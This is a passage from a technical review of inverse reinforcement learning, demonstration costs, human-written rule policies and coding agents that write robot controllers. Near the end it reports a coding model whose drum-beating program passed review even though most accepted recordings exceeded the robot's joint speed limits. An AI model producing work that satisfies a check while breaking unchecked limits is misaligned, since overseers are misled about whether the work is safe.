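They also show that the method needs less data than earlier theory suggested. For rewards that are linear in d features, the gap between the learner's distribution over episodes and the best that the reward class allows shrinks as d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier results gave 1/√n. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. They prove that no method can estimate the reward weights much better than theirs when the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the class fits the expert.

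Behaviour cloning achieves the same d/n rate when d features describe the policy directly, so inverse reinforcement learning does not generally need fewer demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recommend inverse reinforcement learning when a simple reward explains the expert but the policy is hard to describe, and cloning when the policy is simple but the reward is hard to describe.

If the learner stays in the expert's environment, the ambiguity often does no harm, because the rewards that fit the demonstrations all lead to similar behaviour. It matters when someone uses the learned reward in a different environment, as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations from a maximum-entropy expert can resolve the ambiguity if they cover two different discount factors or sufficiently different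 environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently different dynamics can guarantee successful transfer even when they do not fully identify the reward.

### When the whole policy is known

Two of the three algorithms in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assume that the entire policy is known, and the third works from sampled trajectories. A written policy is known in every state, so it can replace demonstrations in the first two.

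The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the subject, gives their condition. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the policy, Pₐ the table when it takes some other action a, and R the list of rewards for each state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every alternative action,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

(I − γP)⁻¹R is the value of each state if the agent keeps following the policy. The condition is therefore met when the policy's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to. Since a reward of zero always meets this condition, Ng and Russell use linear programming to choose a reward that separates the policy's actions from the next best ones, with a penalty for large rewards.

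Knowing an expert's whole policy can greatly reduce the data needed to find the set of all rewards that make the expert optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) proves that a learner who has to query the expert may need at least one query per state, even when the dynamics and the reward have a simple linear structure. If the policy is known in every state, as it is with written rules, there is an algorithm that doesn't need more data as the number of states grows.

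### The inferred reward rationalises mistakes

However, the condition assumes the policy is optimal, and hand-written rules seldom are. Consider a cleaning robot with three states: charged, low battery and stranded. Cleaning takes it from charged to low battery, and from low battery to stranded, where it stays permanently. Charging takes it to charged from either of the first two states. The rule's author forgets about the battery and writes "always clean".

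With γ = 0.9, Ng and Russell's condition requires the stranded state to have at least as high a value as the charged state, because the rule moves the robot to the stranded state when it could have moved it to the charged one. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty weight is between 2 and 2.8, their linear program assigns a reward of 1 to each step in the stranded state and 0 to each step in any other state. With a smaller penalty weight, it also assigns a negative reward to the charged state.

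Suppose the author actually wanted one point for every step of cleaning. Starting from a full battery, the discounted returns are:

| Policy | Return under the author's aim | Return under the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean | 1.9 | 8.1 |
| Clean when charged, charge when low | 5.3 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning on the inferred reward would keep the mistake, and if it started from the better policy, it would introduce it.

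Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that any policy π is the best policy, in the maximum-entropy sense, for the reward β log π(a | s), where β sets how random the expert is. Suppose the robot's rule cleans with probability 0.95 and charges with probability 0.05 in every state. With β = 1, the reward is about −0.05 for cleaning and −3 for charging, even when the battery is low. This reward only restates the policy, and fitting rewards of this form to recordings is equivalent to behaviour cloning.

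Restricting the features can prevent the reward from reproducing a mistake. An example in Lazzati and colleagues' proof has many states, two actions and a single feature, which records only whether the expert chose the first action. If the expert chooses the first action in every state, any non-negative reward for that action fits the expert's choices. If the expert chooses the second action in even one state, only a reward of zero fits, because the two actions must be equally good. One mistake in a long list of rules would therefore reduce the inferred reward to zero.

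The maximum-entropy model works better here. If the expert chooses the first action in 99 of 100 equally likely states, the model gives that action a reward advantage of ln 99, about 4.6 points, and the best policy for that reward chooses it everywhere. This corrects the exception if it was a slip, but only because whoever chose the features decided that the state doesn't matter. It would also remove a good rule if the expert made the exception deliberately.

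Frequent or systematic mistakes are harder to remove. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. They measured how much return the truly optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward. With a maximum-entropy method, the loss was 0.56 with one demonstrator and 0.55 with twenty, because most demonstrators took the long way round at any given shortcut. With Kim and colleagues' own method, the loss fell from 0.39 with one demonstrator to 0.04 with twenty. Their method takes a stated limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum, and keeps only the rewards consistent with all the limits.

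Rules written by several people with different blind spots might work in the same way, although Kim and colleagues did not test written rules. The limits would have to come from outside the rules. For the cleaning robot, the person writing the rules would have to allow for a loss of at least 3.4 points under their own aim, or the method would discard that aim. Estimating that loss requires already knowing a good deal about the reward.

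### Why a written policy does not replace a reward

A written policy can replace the demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning, but this does not provide a way to improve the policy. If the method assumes the policy is optimal, it infers a reward for which the policy is already optimal. If the method allows for mistakes, the features, the rationality assumption or the stated limits determine which parts of the policy count as mistakes. A person has to supply this information about the reward.

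Using reinforcement learning to improve a written policy therefore requires the reward that inverse reinforcement learning was supposed to find. For the cleaning robot, someone has to decide that cleaning earns points and being stranded does not.

Human demonstrations can contain more than the demonstrator could put into rules. A person steering the robot would probably notice the low battery and charge it, even if they had never thought to write that down. A person also adapts to a new setting, which is why Cao and colleagues' remedy can work. Fixed rules usually do not adapt. The rule "always clean" gives the same action however far away the charger is and however long the robot has to work, so running it in more simulators reveals nothing more about what the person who wrote it wanted.

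A written policy can still help check a proposed reward. Lazzati and colleagues measure the mismatch between a policy and a reward as the best possible return under that reward minus the policy's return. For the cleaning robot and its author's aim, the mismatch is 5.3 − 1.9 = 3.4 points, out of a possible 5.3. A mismatch this large means that either the rules are poor or the proposed reward is wrong, and the author would have to look at what the higher-scoring policy does to find out which.

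## What demonstrations and labels cost, and when no one can give them

Most published figures on the cost of demonstrations come from robotics. People usually record robot demonstrations by teleoperation, moving the robot through a task with hand controllers, a headset or a second robot arm while a computer stores the camera images and the robot's movements. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, thinks expense is probably the method's biggest drawback, because every recording occupies both a robot and a person.

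### The price of demonstrations

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PyRUA-DataFarm*, estimated the labour cost of recording demonstrations in North America from their own recordings of five tabletop tasks, such as stacking cups and folding a towel. Each recording took 36 to 65 seconds of an operator's time, including pauses and resets, and produced 11 to 28 seconds of data. They assumed that operators earn $40 an hour, that a quarter of recordings are thrown away, that supervision and checking add 45% to the operator's cost, and that each usable recording costs $0.30 to process.

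If a 28-second recording takes 65 seconds to make, an hour of data needs about 2.3 hours of operator time. At $40 × 1.45 / 0.75, or $77, per hour, that time costs about $180. Processing the 129 recordings adds $39, for a total of about $218, which is near the low end of their results. The average over the five tasks was $286, and other plausible assumptions gave figures from $190 to $520. Robots, floor space and operator training are extra. In China, they got a quote of about 800 yuan ($117) per hour of data for the complete service.

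Operators' wages are probably a small part of the Chinese price. *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("120 yuan a day to be a robot's 'teacher'"; 钛媒体, 2026) reports on collectors who earn 120 yuan a day, or 15 yuan an hour over an eight-hour day. Even if an hour of data took four hours of work, their pay would come to 60 of the 800 yuan.

Four person-hours of work per hour of recorded demonstrations is a realistic figure. For *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators worked four eight-hour days to record 600 demonstrations. Those 64 person-hours produced 24 hours of data, which is 2.7 person-hours per hour of data. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), teleoperation occupied two people and yielded about 14 minutes of data per person-hour, or about 4.3 person-hours per hour of data.

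Some groups now collect data on a far larger scale. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) draws on records from more than 200,000 hours of collection. Takanami, Khrapchenkov and colleagues ran a fleet of Toyota service robots in homes, shops, kitchens and warehouses (*AIRoA MoMa*, 2026). Allshire, Singh and colleagues released a public dataset, ABC-130K (*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, 2026). The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives figures for another dataset, AgiBot World.

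| Collection | Hours | Robots | Size in other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maniformer team | 207,030 | – | 20,253 task records |
| Takanami and colleagues | over 80,000 | 56, at eight sites | 2.47 million task attempts |
| ABC-130K | 3,553 | – | 134,806 episodes of 195 tasks |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | 100 | over a million recordings |

At $117 to $290 an hour, recording ABC-130K again would cost between about $416,000 and $1.03 million.

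Much of the data people record is never used for training. Of the 80,809 hours in Takanami and colleagues' pool, about 38,000 belonged to the 75 tasks they kept, and they trained their policy on 15,952. Some of the unused hours were good data for tasks they didn't select. Even so, a budget based only on the hours needed for training would be far too low.

Filming people doing a task with their own hands takes less time than collecting demonstrations by teleoperation. In the virtual try-on work, one person-hour produced 214 episodes of human video but only 38 by teleoperation. *RoboPaint* (2026) found that teleoperation took between 2.57 and 5.33 times as long as recording a person, with the largest gaps on tasks such as folding clothes. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026) needed about a minute of human time for a video and a scan, from which a computer generated 2,000 robot demonstrations in two and a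 half hours. These methods save human time, but they still need someone who can do the task by hand.

For a language model, a demonstration is an example of a good answer. Its cost depends on how long an expert takes to write it, so short answers cost far less than long ones. OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test built from professional work, suggests what long examples cost, although it was made for evaluation, not training. Its tasks took an expert about seven hours on average, and comparing two answers took a grader more than an hour. At an assumed $50 an hour, a thousand such examples would cost about $350,000 and a thousand comparisons over $50,000.

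### What 200,000 labels cost

DAgger needs labels in addition to the initial demonstrations. Suppose it runs for 20 rounds of 50 episodes, with 200 steps per episode. The expert must label 20 × 50 × 200 = 200,000 states. At two seconds per label, this takes about 111 hours and costs about $4,400 at $40 an hour.

Recordings supply actions much faster than labelling does. Takanami and colleagues store ten state–action pairs per second, so 200,000 pairs fit into 5.6 hours of data. Recording that much data would take about 15 hours of work at *Zetta-RSR*'s rate. The figure of two seconds per label is an assumption. A person who labels at the speed of the task, as with Ross and colleagues' racing game, would finish sooner but have almost no time to think about an unfamiliar state.

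If labelling is about as tiring as teleoperation, 111 hours of it would take one person more than 100 sessions at an ordinary screen or about 350 in a virtual-reality headset. This estimate uses the Maniformer study, where operators worked for an average of 62 minutes at a screen and 19 minutes in a headset before they reported discomfort. The study had only nine sessions per device, and the team excluded two of the headset sessions.

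### Asking less often

The expert rarely needs to label every state. In human-gated DAgger, the expert takes over only when the learner struggles, but *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the expert still has to watch the robot the whole time. In robot-gated methods, a program decides when to call the expert. According to *Physical AI*, one such method, ThriftyDAgger, calls the expert when several copies of the policy disagree, which suggests an unfamiliar state, or when the estimated chance of completing the task is low.

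Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, train the program to predict when a person would step in. It learns to give a score of −1 to the expert's own actions and +1 to any of the learner's actions that differ too much from the expert's, and it asks for help when the score passes a threshold. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions score highly, so it asks less often. The paper reports a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. ThriftyDAgger already asks for help selectively, so this figure does not measure the saving over labelling everything.

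No rule for when to ask a human for help seems to be best on every task. *Reward-DAgger* (2026) compared three such rules, each starting from the same policies. On a stacking task, success rose from 65% to 80% with the paper's own rule, which uses a model of task progress, and fell to 55% with ThriftyDAgger. On another task, ThriftyDAgger did better than the paper's rule, 50% to 45%.

The timing of the request matters too. If the expert takes over too early, much of the recording repeats what the learner can already do, and if too late, the recording begins after the mistake. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the expert's first movements to adjust the timing. The program requests help earlier next time if the expert starts by undoing what the robot just did, and later if the policy would have acted as the expert did. With the same number of expert actions, their method led to higher success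 than the alternatives in most settings they tested.

Sharing one person among several robots saves more labour. In *Zetta-RSR*, one operator supervised four robots and collected 600 recordings in six to seven hours, while 600 ordinary demonstrations had taken 64 person-hours. The starting policy had already taken 32 person-hours, so the total was 38 to 39. This total excludes the labour of preparing the simulation that supplied part of the final data.

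However, fewer demonstrations don't always mean less of a person's time. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm 20 demonstrations to start from, then let an operator correct it during reinforcement learning. The resulting policy outperformed one cloned from 100 demonstrations on all five tasks, for example by 96% to 60% on the harder of two peg insertions. But recording the 100 demonstrations for peg insertion took only about 30 minutes. Recording 20 took about six minutes, and training then took up to 45 minutes with an operator ready to step in. Besides the operator's time, the method needed a reward for success.

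### How good the answers are

People tend to be worse at labelling than at acting. *Power to the People*, a 2014 review by Amershi and colleagues, describes people who taught a learner by answering its questions and were annoyed by the constant stream of them. In 2017, Laskey and colleagues compared labelling with demonstration on a robot that had to separate objects on a table. When people labelled states the robot had reached on its own, their answers could be highly inconsistent. In simulation, labelling the learner's states gave better results than demonstration for a simple linear learner, but not for deep networks. This agrees with later theory that recorded demonstrations are often enough for a learner that can represent the expert's policy.

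One likely reason is that people steer by watching the effects of what they do, and someone who labels a learner's states gets no such feedback. In Maniformer's simulated reaching task, adding a 200-millisecond delay to the controls raised the average time to reach a two-centimetre target from about 13 seconds to 26.

Operators take weeks to build skill. Six of the Maniformer team's operators went from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030 over five to seven weeks. 钛媒体 reports that some collectors quit within a month, so they would leave before reaching that speed. The work is also monotonous. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. *FieldGen* (2025) states, without measuring it, that operators tire and drift into stereotyped movements.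 *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) cites earlier datasets in which quality varied considerably between operators, especially novices.

Learners pick up these faults, though they copy detours more fully than jerky motion. When the Maniformer team trained policies on demonstrations with unnecessary detours, the policies kept about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness.

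In another of the team's experiments, the robot had to pick up a block outside its camera's view with the nearer hand. When the operator's demonstrations reached straight for the block because the operator already knew where it was, the trained policy chose the correct hand about half the time, no better than chance. When the operator first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. In the first kind of demonstration, the operator relied on information the policy couldn't see, which is a well-known problem in imitation learning.

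### When no person can answer

Some tasks have no human oracle at any price. How much a person could still write down depends on why.

People may be too slow to provide labels. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to control a tokamak, a machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second. At two seconds per label, a person would need more than five hours to label one second of operation, and nobody can intuitively choose 19 voltages at once. A physicist could still state a rough policy in higher-level terms, such as pushing the plasma back when it drifts upwards. Conventional plasma controllers work on much the same principle.

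A person can demonstrate a task by moving a robot hand remotely, but the dexterous-hands survey notes that operators don't touch the objects, so the recordings don't show how people use contact. A rule such as "tighten the grip if the object slips" is easy to write, but the hand needs a sensor that can detect slipping.

Driving has plenty of experts, but the learner can't safely make the mistakes that experts must label for DAgger. In one example from Cai and colleagues' work in a driving simulator, the car ahead suddenly turned right, and a rule for requesting expert help when the policy is uncertain failed to detect the danger. On a real road, the expert would have had to notice it without being prompted. Many parts of a rough driving policy are easy to state, such as braking when the gap ahead is too short for the current speed.

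When many agents act at once, even an expert who knows what each one should do runs out of time. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles that Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2019, includes one with 27 marines, each of which needs its own action. Labelling all of them takes 54 seconds per step at two seconds each, and the 200,000 states from the earlier calculation would take 3,000 hours. Yet a player can write "everyone in range shoots the same enemy" in a few seconds, and the rule covers every marine. This is where written rules save the most labelling. (The operator in *Zetta-RSR* could manage four robots because nobody had to choose every action for each of them.)

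A new domain has no experts yet. Based on the Maniformer team's figures, a new teleoperation system may have no really proficient operators for about its first month. People can still list the steps of a task. Before data collection began, Takanami and colleagues wrote sequences of up to 21 steps per task, such as moving to a shelf and grasping a bottle. These sequences are rough step-level policies, but they don't specify how to move the arm, and most people couldn't write that part.

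Finally, a task may be beyond any human expert. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues give the example of Go, where a program that learned from scratch outperformed an earlier one that began by imitating expert players. A strong player could have written down advice, but the program didn't need it, because the reward for winning is simple to define and practice games are easy to generate. Where the reward is harder to define, people may still be able to judge what they can't do themselves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues compare this to a sports coach who gives useful feedback to a better athlete.

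### Programs as oracles

A task without a human oracle may still have a program that can serve as one. Tokamaks have conventional controllers, StarCraft has built-in computer players, and a stronger language model can label data for a weaker one. Unlike a person, such a program doesn't tire, and it can label 200,000 states with little effort. A learner that only copies the program will do little better than the program does, as Cheng and colleagues showed, but the same is true of a learner that only copies a person.

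If no controller exists, a coding model can now often write one. Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave an AI agent a description of each tabletop task and one short recording of the robot in the scene. The agent rebuilt the scene in a simulator and wrote a program to do the task. A separate agent had already written a test for success. The first agent could not read the test but received the result for each attempt. A video model then made the simulated recordings look like real camera footage.

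Policies trained only on this data succeeded in 93 of 100 trials on the real robot, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of human demonstrations. With a new tablecloth and coloured light, the scores were 87 and 46. Policies trained on the same simulated movements, but with ordinary simulator images instead of realistic footage, succeeded only 26 times in the original scene. The first hour of data for a task cost $107 on average, and each further hour cost $81.

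*SUN* (2026) made a similar comparison with a controller that had to be trained first. The controller became cheaper than a person after 16 to 57 successful demonstrations, depending on the task, with the person's time priced at only $7.25 an hour. At $40 an hour, it would become cheaper sooner.

For tasks that a simulator can reproduce, this is a good solution to the shortage of demonstrators. But it still needs a written policy, which is the agent's program, and a reward. The agent improved its program by trying it out and reading the verdicts, which served as the reward.

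Faults that the test does not check for can therefore end up in the data. One of the coding models wrote a drum-beating program that passed its review, but four of the five accepted recordings exceeded the speed limit of the robot's joints, which the review had not checked. A team that already has a reliable controller has little reason to write new rules just to get labels. Otherwise, the team needs to obtain a policy, and whoever writes it should state the robot's limits as explicitly as the goal.

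## Getting a policy from people in words and rules

A rule such as "everyone in range shoots the same enemy" is quick to write, but a computer cannot run it as written. Someone still has to decide which enemy to shoot first, how a marine can tell what is in range, and what it should do when it sees no enemy. The person who knows the task can share this work with an interface designer or, more recently, with a language model.

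### Building rules from ready-made checks

In Silva and Gombolay's procedure, the designers first choose the state checks and actions that people can use. Each check must be a yes-or-no question that people can understand without training, such as "Is the fire to my west?", and that the program can answer from the numbers the learner receives. A StarCraft player has thousands of possible actions if every unit's abilities are counted separately, so Silva and Gombolay cut the list to 44 broad ones, such as "Build Pylon", before writing their own rules for the game.

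Next, the person watches the task and talks through a strategy before opening the interface, where they pick checks and actions from a list. The program assembles these into a decision tree. Every check has a "yes" branch and a "no" branch, and every branch leads to an action or another check, so a finished tree is a complete policy.

Longer trees are not always better. Silva and Gombolay tried trees of several lengths for a StarCraft minigame in which three marines hunt small enemies called zerglings. With seven checks, the marines spread out too far and died quickly. With fifteen, they moved more than they shot, and the zerglings overran them.

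### The wildfire study

Silva and Gombolay tested the procedure on 15 people aged 21 to 29, in sessions of about 45 minutes. The task was to keep two drones above two moving wildfires on a 500-by-500 grid. A drone can move north, south, east or west. Its six inputs are its north–south and east–west distances from each fire and whether it is the closer drone to each fire. Both drones follow the same policy and cannot communicate. The reward is minus the distance between the drones and the centres of the fires, so a perfect score is zero.

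One participant's first strategy was for a drone to go to the first fire if it was the closest drone to that fire, and otherwise to the second. Another wanted the drone to pick a direction, see whether the distance shrank, and then "add some angle towards a direction in another axis". A drone that can move in only four directions cannot add an angle, and it would also need to remember earlier distances. The descriptions Silva and Gombolay print from during and after participants' use of the interface are much simpler, such as moving south if the fire is south.

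Some of the participants' policies contain mistakes. One participant, summarizing their policy afterwards, had the drone move east when the fire was to the west. Another sent a drone north if it was closest to neither fire. Under that rule, when one drone is closest to both fires, it flies to the first fire and the other drone flies north, regardless of where the second fire is.

Silva and Gombolay then turned each tree into a trainable network and improved it by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained networks of the same kind from random starting values. These are the median scores:

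| | Participants' rules | Random start |
|---|---|---|
| First 50 episodes | −23 | −87 |
| Last 50 episodes | −7.9 | −52 |

The participants' rules scored better at the start of training than the random networks did at the end. The random networks were the strongest baseline, and LOKI did not beat them even with the best participant's rules as its teacher.

The test statistics give some idea of how individual participants did. Silva and Gombolay used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the 15 differences by size and adds up the ranks of those that go against the overall result. Before training this sum was 1, so only one participant's rules did worse than a random network, and by the smallest margin of the 15. After training it was 15, so between one and five participants' networks did worse. Comparing each participant's network before and after training gives a sum of 4, so training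 made one or two of them worse.

This is good evidence that people can write useful rules for an easy task, but the participants were mostly computer science students, who are used to thinking in if-then statements. Experience with robots or strategy games made no detectable difference to the results, though a study of 15 people could only have detected a large effect.

The designers had also solved much of the problem in advance. The hardest part of the task is deciding which drone goes to which fire, and the "closest drone" check nearly settles that. The reward measures distance to the fire, so a programmer who read it could write "move towards the fire" without asking anyone. The participants' rules saved training time, but they probably added little to what the designers had already put into the checks and the reward.

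### From free description to a decision tree

Some people would rather describe a strategy in their own words than build a tree. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) trained a model to translate such descriptions into trees. They used two driving tasks. In one, a taxi driver chooses between a city with many passengers but heavy traffic and a village with no traffic but a possible wait. In the other, a car has to travel fast on a three-lane highway without crashing.

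Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, saw pictures and a description of a task. They filled in a tree of up to fifteen boxes from a fixed list of checks and actions, then described the tree in prose. The researchers kept only descriptions that matched their trees, 200 for each task, averaging 80 to 90 words. They added automatic paraphrases and trained the model on the result.

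The model got the entire tree right for 87% of descriptions in the taxi task and 81% in the highway task. An existing method for generating trees from text did almost as well, with 86% and 80%. Most individual entries were correct even when the tree was not. How much a wrong entry matters depends on its position, since a reversed check at the top of a tree sends every state down the wrong branch, while a wrong action at the bottom may never be used.

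These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for people who start with words. The workers were describing trees they had just built from the permitted checks, and Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that this shaped the workers' wording. The wildfire participant who wanted to add an angle had a strategy that no tree built from the permitted checks could express, so even a perfect translator would have had to change it.

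Tambwekar and colleagues also used the translated trees as starting points for reinforcement learning. In both tasks, training from the best tree began at and reached higher rewards than training from a random start. But they picked that tree from 15 to 25 trees, so we can't tell from this result how much a typical description helps.

A person who gives a description should be able to check the resulting policy. In a separate experiment, 231 people tried to predict a simulated car's next action from its policy, shown as a tree, as prose or as a program. People predicted more accurately with the tree than with prose, but they rated a simplified prose version as more useful. Those with little computing experience also predicted better with the simplified prose. The program ranked last for ease of use, and one participant called it "functionally useless". It therefore seems safer to ask people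 what their rules will do in a few situations than to ask whether the rules look right.

### Language models as authors

General-purpose language models can now write a policy as a program without a special dataset of descriptions and trees. ARCHITECT, the system in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), needs no demonstrations because it writes robot code from a spoken-style instruction and revises the code when a human supervisor corrects it. In other recent work, the language model also has to come up with the strategy.

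Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, gave a language model descriptions of the states and actions and the code of the reward function, but no description of how the environment responds to actions. The model wrote ten policies, a program ran them, and the model reviewed the best one and wrote ten more. This method, PromptPO, matched or beat the best of several reinforcement learning algorithms on 15 of 19 tasks, including simulations of insulin dosing and highway merging. On 11 tasks it needed less than a tenth as much practice.

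The model may have seen many of these tasks during its training. In one early test it reproduced the layout of a maze from public documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill drew a new maze. They also generated five random grid worlds with unfamiliar rules. PromptPO matched reinforcement learning on all five, usually by writing a standard planning algorithm, although neither solved the two hardest.

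In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) also let the model read the environment's source code, which specifies how every action changes the state and what earns a reward. They used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-6 Astra. On 16 tasks, the agent could test its programs for up to 1,600 episodes per task, and it beat a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on 15 of them.

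One of these tasks was a StarCraft battle. The agent's program has each zealot, a close-range fighter, rank the enemy's long-range units by distance, health and shields, and attack the one at the top. All five zealots use the same ranking formula, so they tend to pick the same target without communicating. Allied long-range units retreat when an enemy zealot comes within 2.8 map units, and shoot again when it is safe. A player could have stated both rules in a sentence, but the agent supplied the ranking formula and the 2.8-unit threshold.

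Zhang, Cui and colleagues also tested how much demonstrations add when the source code is available. They used six tasks from BabyAI, a collection of grid puzzles with written instructions, and did not let the agent practise.

| Method | Demonstrations per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with source code | 0 | 100% |
| Coding agent with source code | 64 | 100% |
| Coding agent with source code | 256 | 98.8% |
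| Coding agent with source code | 2,000 | 99.3% |
| Decision Transformer, the best learned method | 2,000 | 65.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | 2,000 | 52.7% |

The agent didn't need demonstrations here, because the source code contains the rules of each puzzle and the meaning of each instruction. But the comparison with the learned methods is uneven, because they had only the recordings. The researchers also ran those methods only on the full set, so the table doesn't show how many demonstrations would make up for not having the source code.

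The runs without source code help separate the two. On the 16 tasks with practice, the agent still had the documentation and its own test results. It did better with the source code on eight tasks, worse on three and equally well on five. Most gaps were small. The largest was on a two-legged walking task, where the average score fell from 296 to 236 without the code.

The code mattered far more when the agent could not practise. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to complete four jobs, and the agent had only recordings to learn from. When few of the recordings showed success, its policies finished all four jobs in 92% of episodes with the source code and 3% without it. An agent can evidently learn most of what is in the code by practising, but if it can't practise, it needs the code or good demonstrations.

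Model fees averaged between $1 and $26 per task with practice, and about $3 for a BabyAI task, far less than the price of an hour of teleoperated robot data. However, every task in this study already had a simulator, and building one for a new task would be expensive.

In *HuGo* (Choi, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model writes code to control a humanoid robot. The code reads the positions of the robot and nearby objects and outputs ten numbers at each step, which specify how to walk, where to put each hand and how high to hold the body. A separate, already trained controller turns these into joint movements. After each test, the model uses the numbers and selected video frames to identify what went wrong, then edits the code.

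With one of the two controllers tested, the resulting policies succeeded in 76% to 100% of attempts on five simulated tasks, such as pressing a button and lifting a box. Reinforcement learning with hand-designed rewards reached at most 11%, even after 384 million steps. A method that learns from human video did as well as HuGo at pushing open a door and better at carrying a bread box (98% to 81%).

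A single run of HuGo is unreliable, with success averaging 44% across the tasks and both controllers. When Choi and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the best policy, the average rose to 79%, for about $11 in fees. One policy pressed a button in 90% of simulated attempts but only 20% of attempts on the physical robot, because the hand stopped a few centimetres short. They raised its success on the physical robot to 90% with three rounds of successful edits based on recordings of that robot.

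Results from these studies are hard to compare. *ControlHarbor* (2026), a benchmark for controllers written by coding agents, points out that earlier studies each used a different search procedure and scorer, and tested robustness only afterwards, if at all. The number of tasks on which an agent "beats reinforcement learning" also depends on how well the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning.

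### What people still specify when a model writes the code

A policy that a language model devises is not strictly human-specified, because no person stated its rules. People still specify much of the setting in which the model works. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), an agent writes programs that control the flow of a fluid, and it is explicitly allowed to change only the controller.

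| Work | What people supply | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* | Simulator, reward, control interface | Controller |
| Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill | Descriptions of states and actions, reward | Policy and a summary of each test |
| Zhang, Cui and colleagues | Source code including the reward, or documentation and scores | Policy |
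| Choi and colleagues | Task description, meaning of each input and command, test for success, motor controller | High-level policy |

Every row includes some measure of success. In HuGo, the test for success serves as the reward, because the program accepts an edit only if the success rate goes up and picks the best of ten policies in the same way. Choi and colleagues describe HuGo as free of task-specific reward design, but it avoids only the usual work of rewarding each stage of a movement.

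People can also supply a fact the model is missing. In the two hardest grid worlds, the goal gives a reward only if the agent has visited two special cells in the right order. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill told the model that the agent had to visit those cells, PromptPO produced a policy that did so. In HuGo's box-lifting task, the robot's arms kept knocking the box off its stand. The model identified that the box fell but did not connect this with how the arms approached. A short hint about the geometry raised the success rate with the less accurate controller from 25% to 72%.

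A person has to understand what the policy is doing to give a hint like this. *Declarative Reactive Robot Behaviors from Imperative Language Models* (2026) presents readable scripts, which users can inspect and refine, as an advantage over neural networks. That is true for programmers, but judging by how Tambwekar and colleagues' participants coped with programs, most other people would need the script in another form or a chance to watch it run.

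### What people cannot put into words

The main objection to written policies is that people can do many things they cannot explain, as Abbeel and Ng found with driving. The problem is worse for movement, because the skill depends on timing and force, which most people cannot quantify.

Writing a policy by hand is difficult even for cart-pole. Silva and Gombolay knew the task well and wrote a tree with nine checks for it, but without training, its longest run was about 80 steps out of 500. Their prose summary of the rules has the cart move in the direction opposite to the pole's lean, which would make the pole fall faster. The tree itself probably had the direction right, since a reversed tree would have failed much sooner, but people can easily make this mistake when describing a movement.

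Language models have similar difficulties. PromptPO's four losses to reinforcement learning all involved simulated bodies and mechanisms that the policy controls through raw forces, including a jointed pole on a cart. It did well on robot-arm tasks where an action specifies where to move the gripper. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found the same weakness on tasks with a simulated human-like hand, such as turning a pen and opening a door. Their agent averaged 17 points, compared with 35 for behaviour cloning, although the agent had the recordings as well as the source code.

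In some movement tasks, the agent in effect used behaviour cloning instead of writing rules. For HalfCheetah, the simulated running figure, it fitted a statistical model to 10,000 recorded steps and used the model to predict each action. The program scored 41.0, almost exactly the average of the recordings. A similar program for a walking figure predicted the recorded actions in promising states more accurately, but in at least 67 of 100 test episodes the figure ended up behind where it started.

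These experiments tested models, so they are only indirect evidence about people. A model's knowledge of movement is limited, perhaps because it comes largely from what people have written. But PromptPO also generated the same simple type of controller for every robot, and a better type might have performed better.

One good counterexample shows that rules can express a motor skill, even if nobody could have written them down from experience alone. On a two-legged walking task, Zhang, Cui and colleagues' agent wrote explicit rules that scored 296, against 209 for a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The agent needed about 530,000 practice steps to reach its target score of 171, nearly as many as the algorithm. In one revision, it saw the walker fall and lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22. A person might think to say "switch legs once you are moving fast enough", but could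 not know the threshold without trying it.

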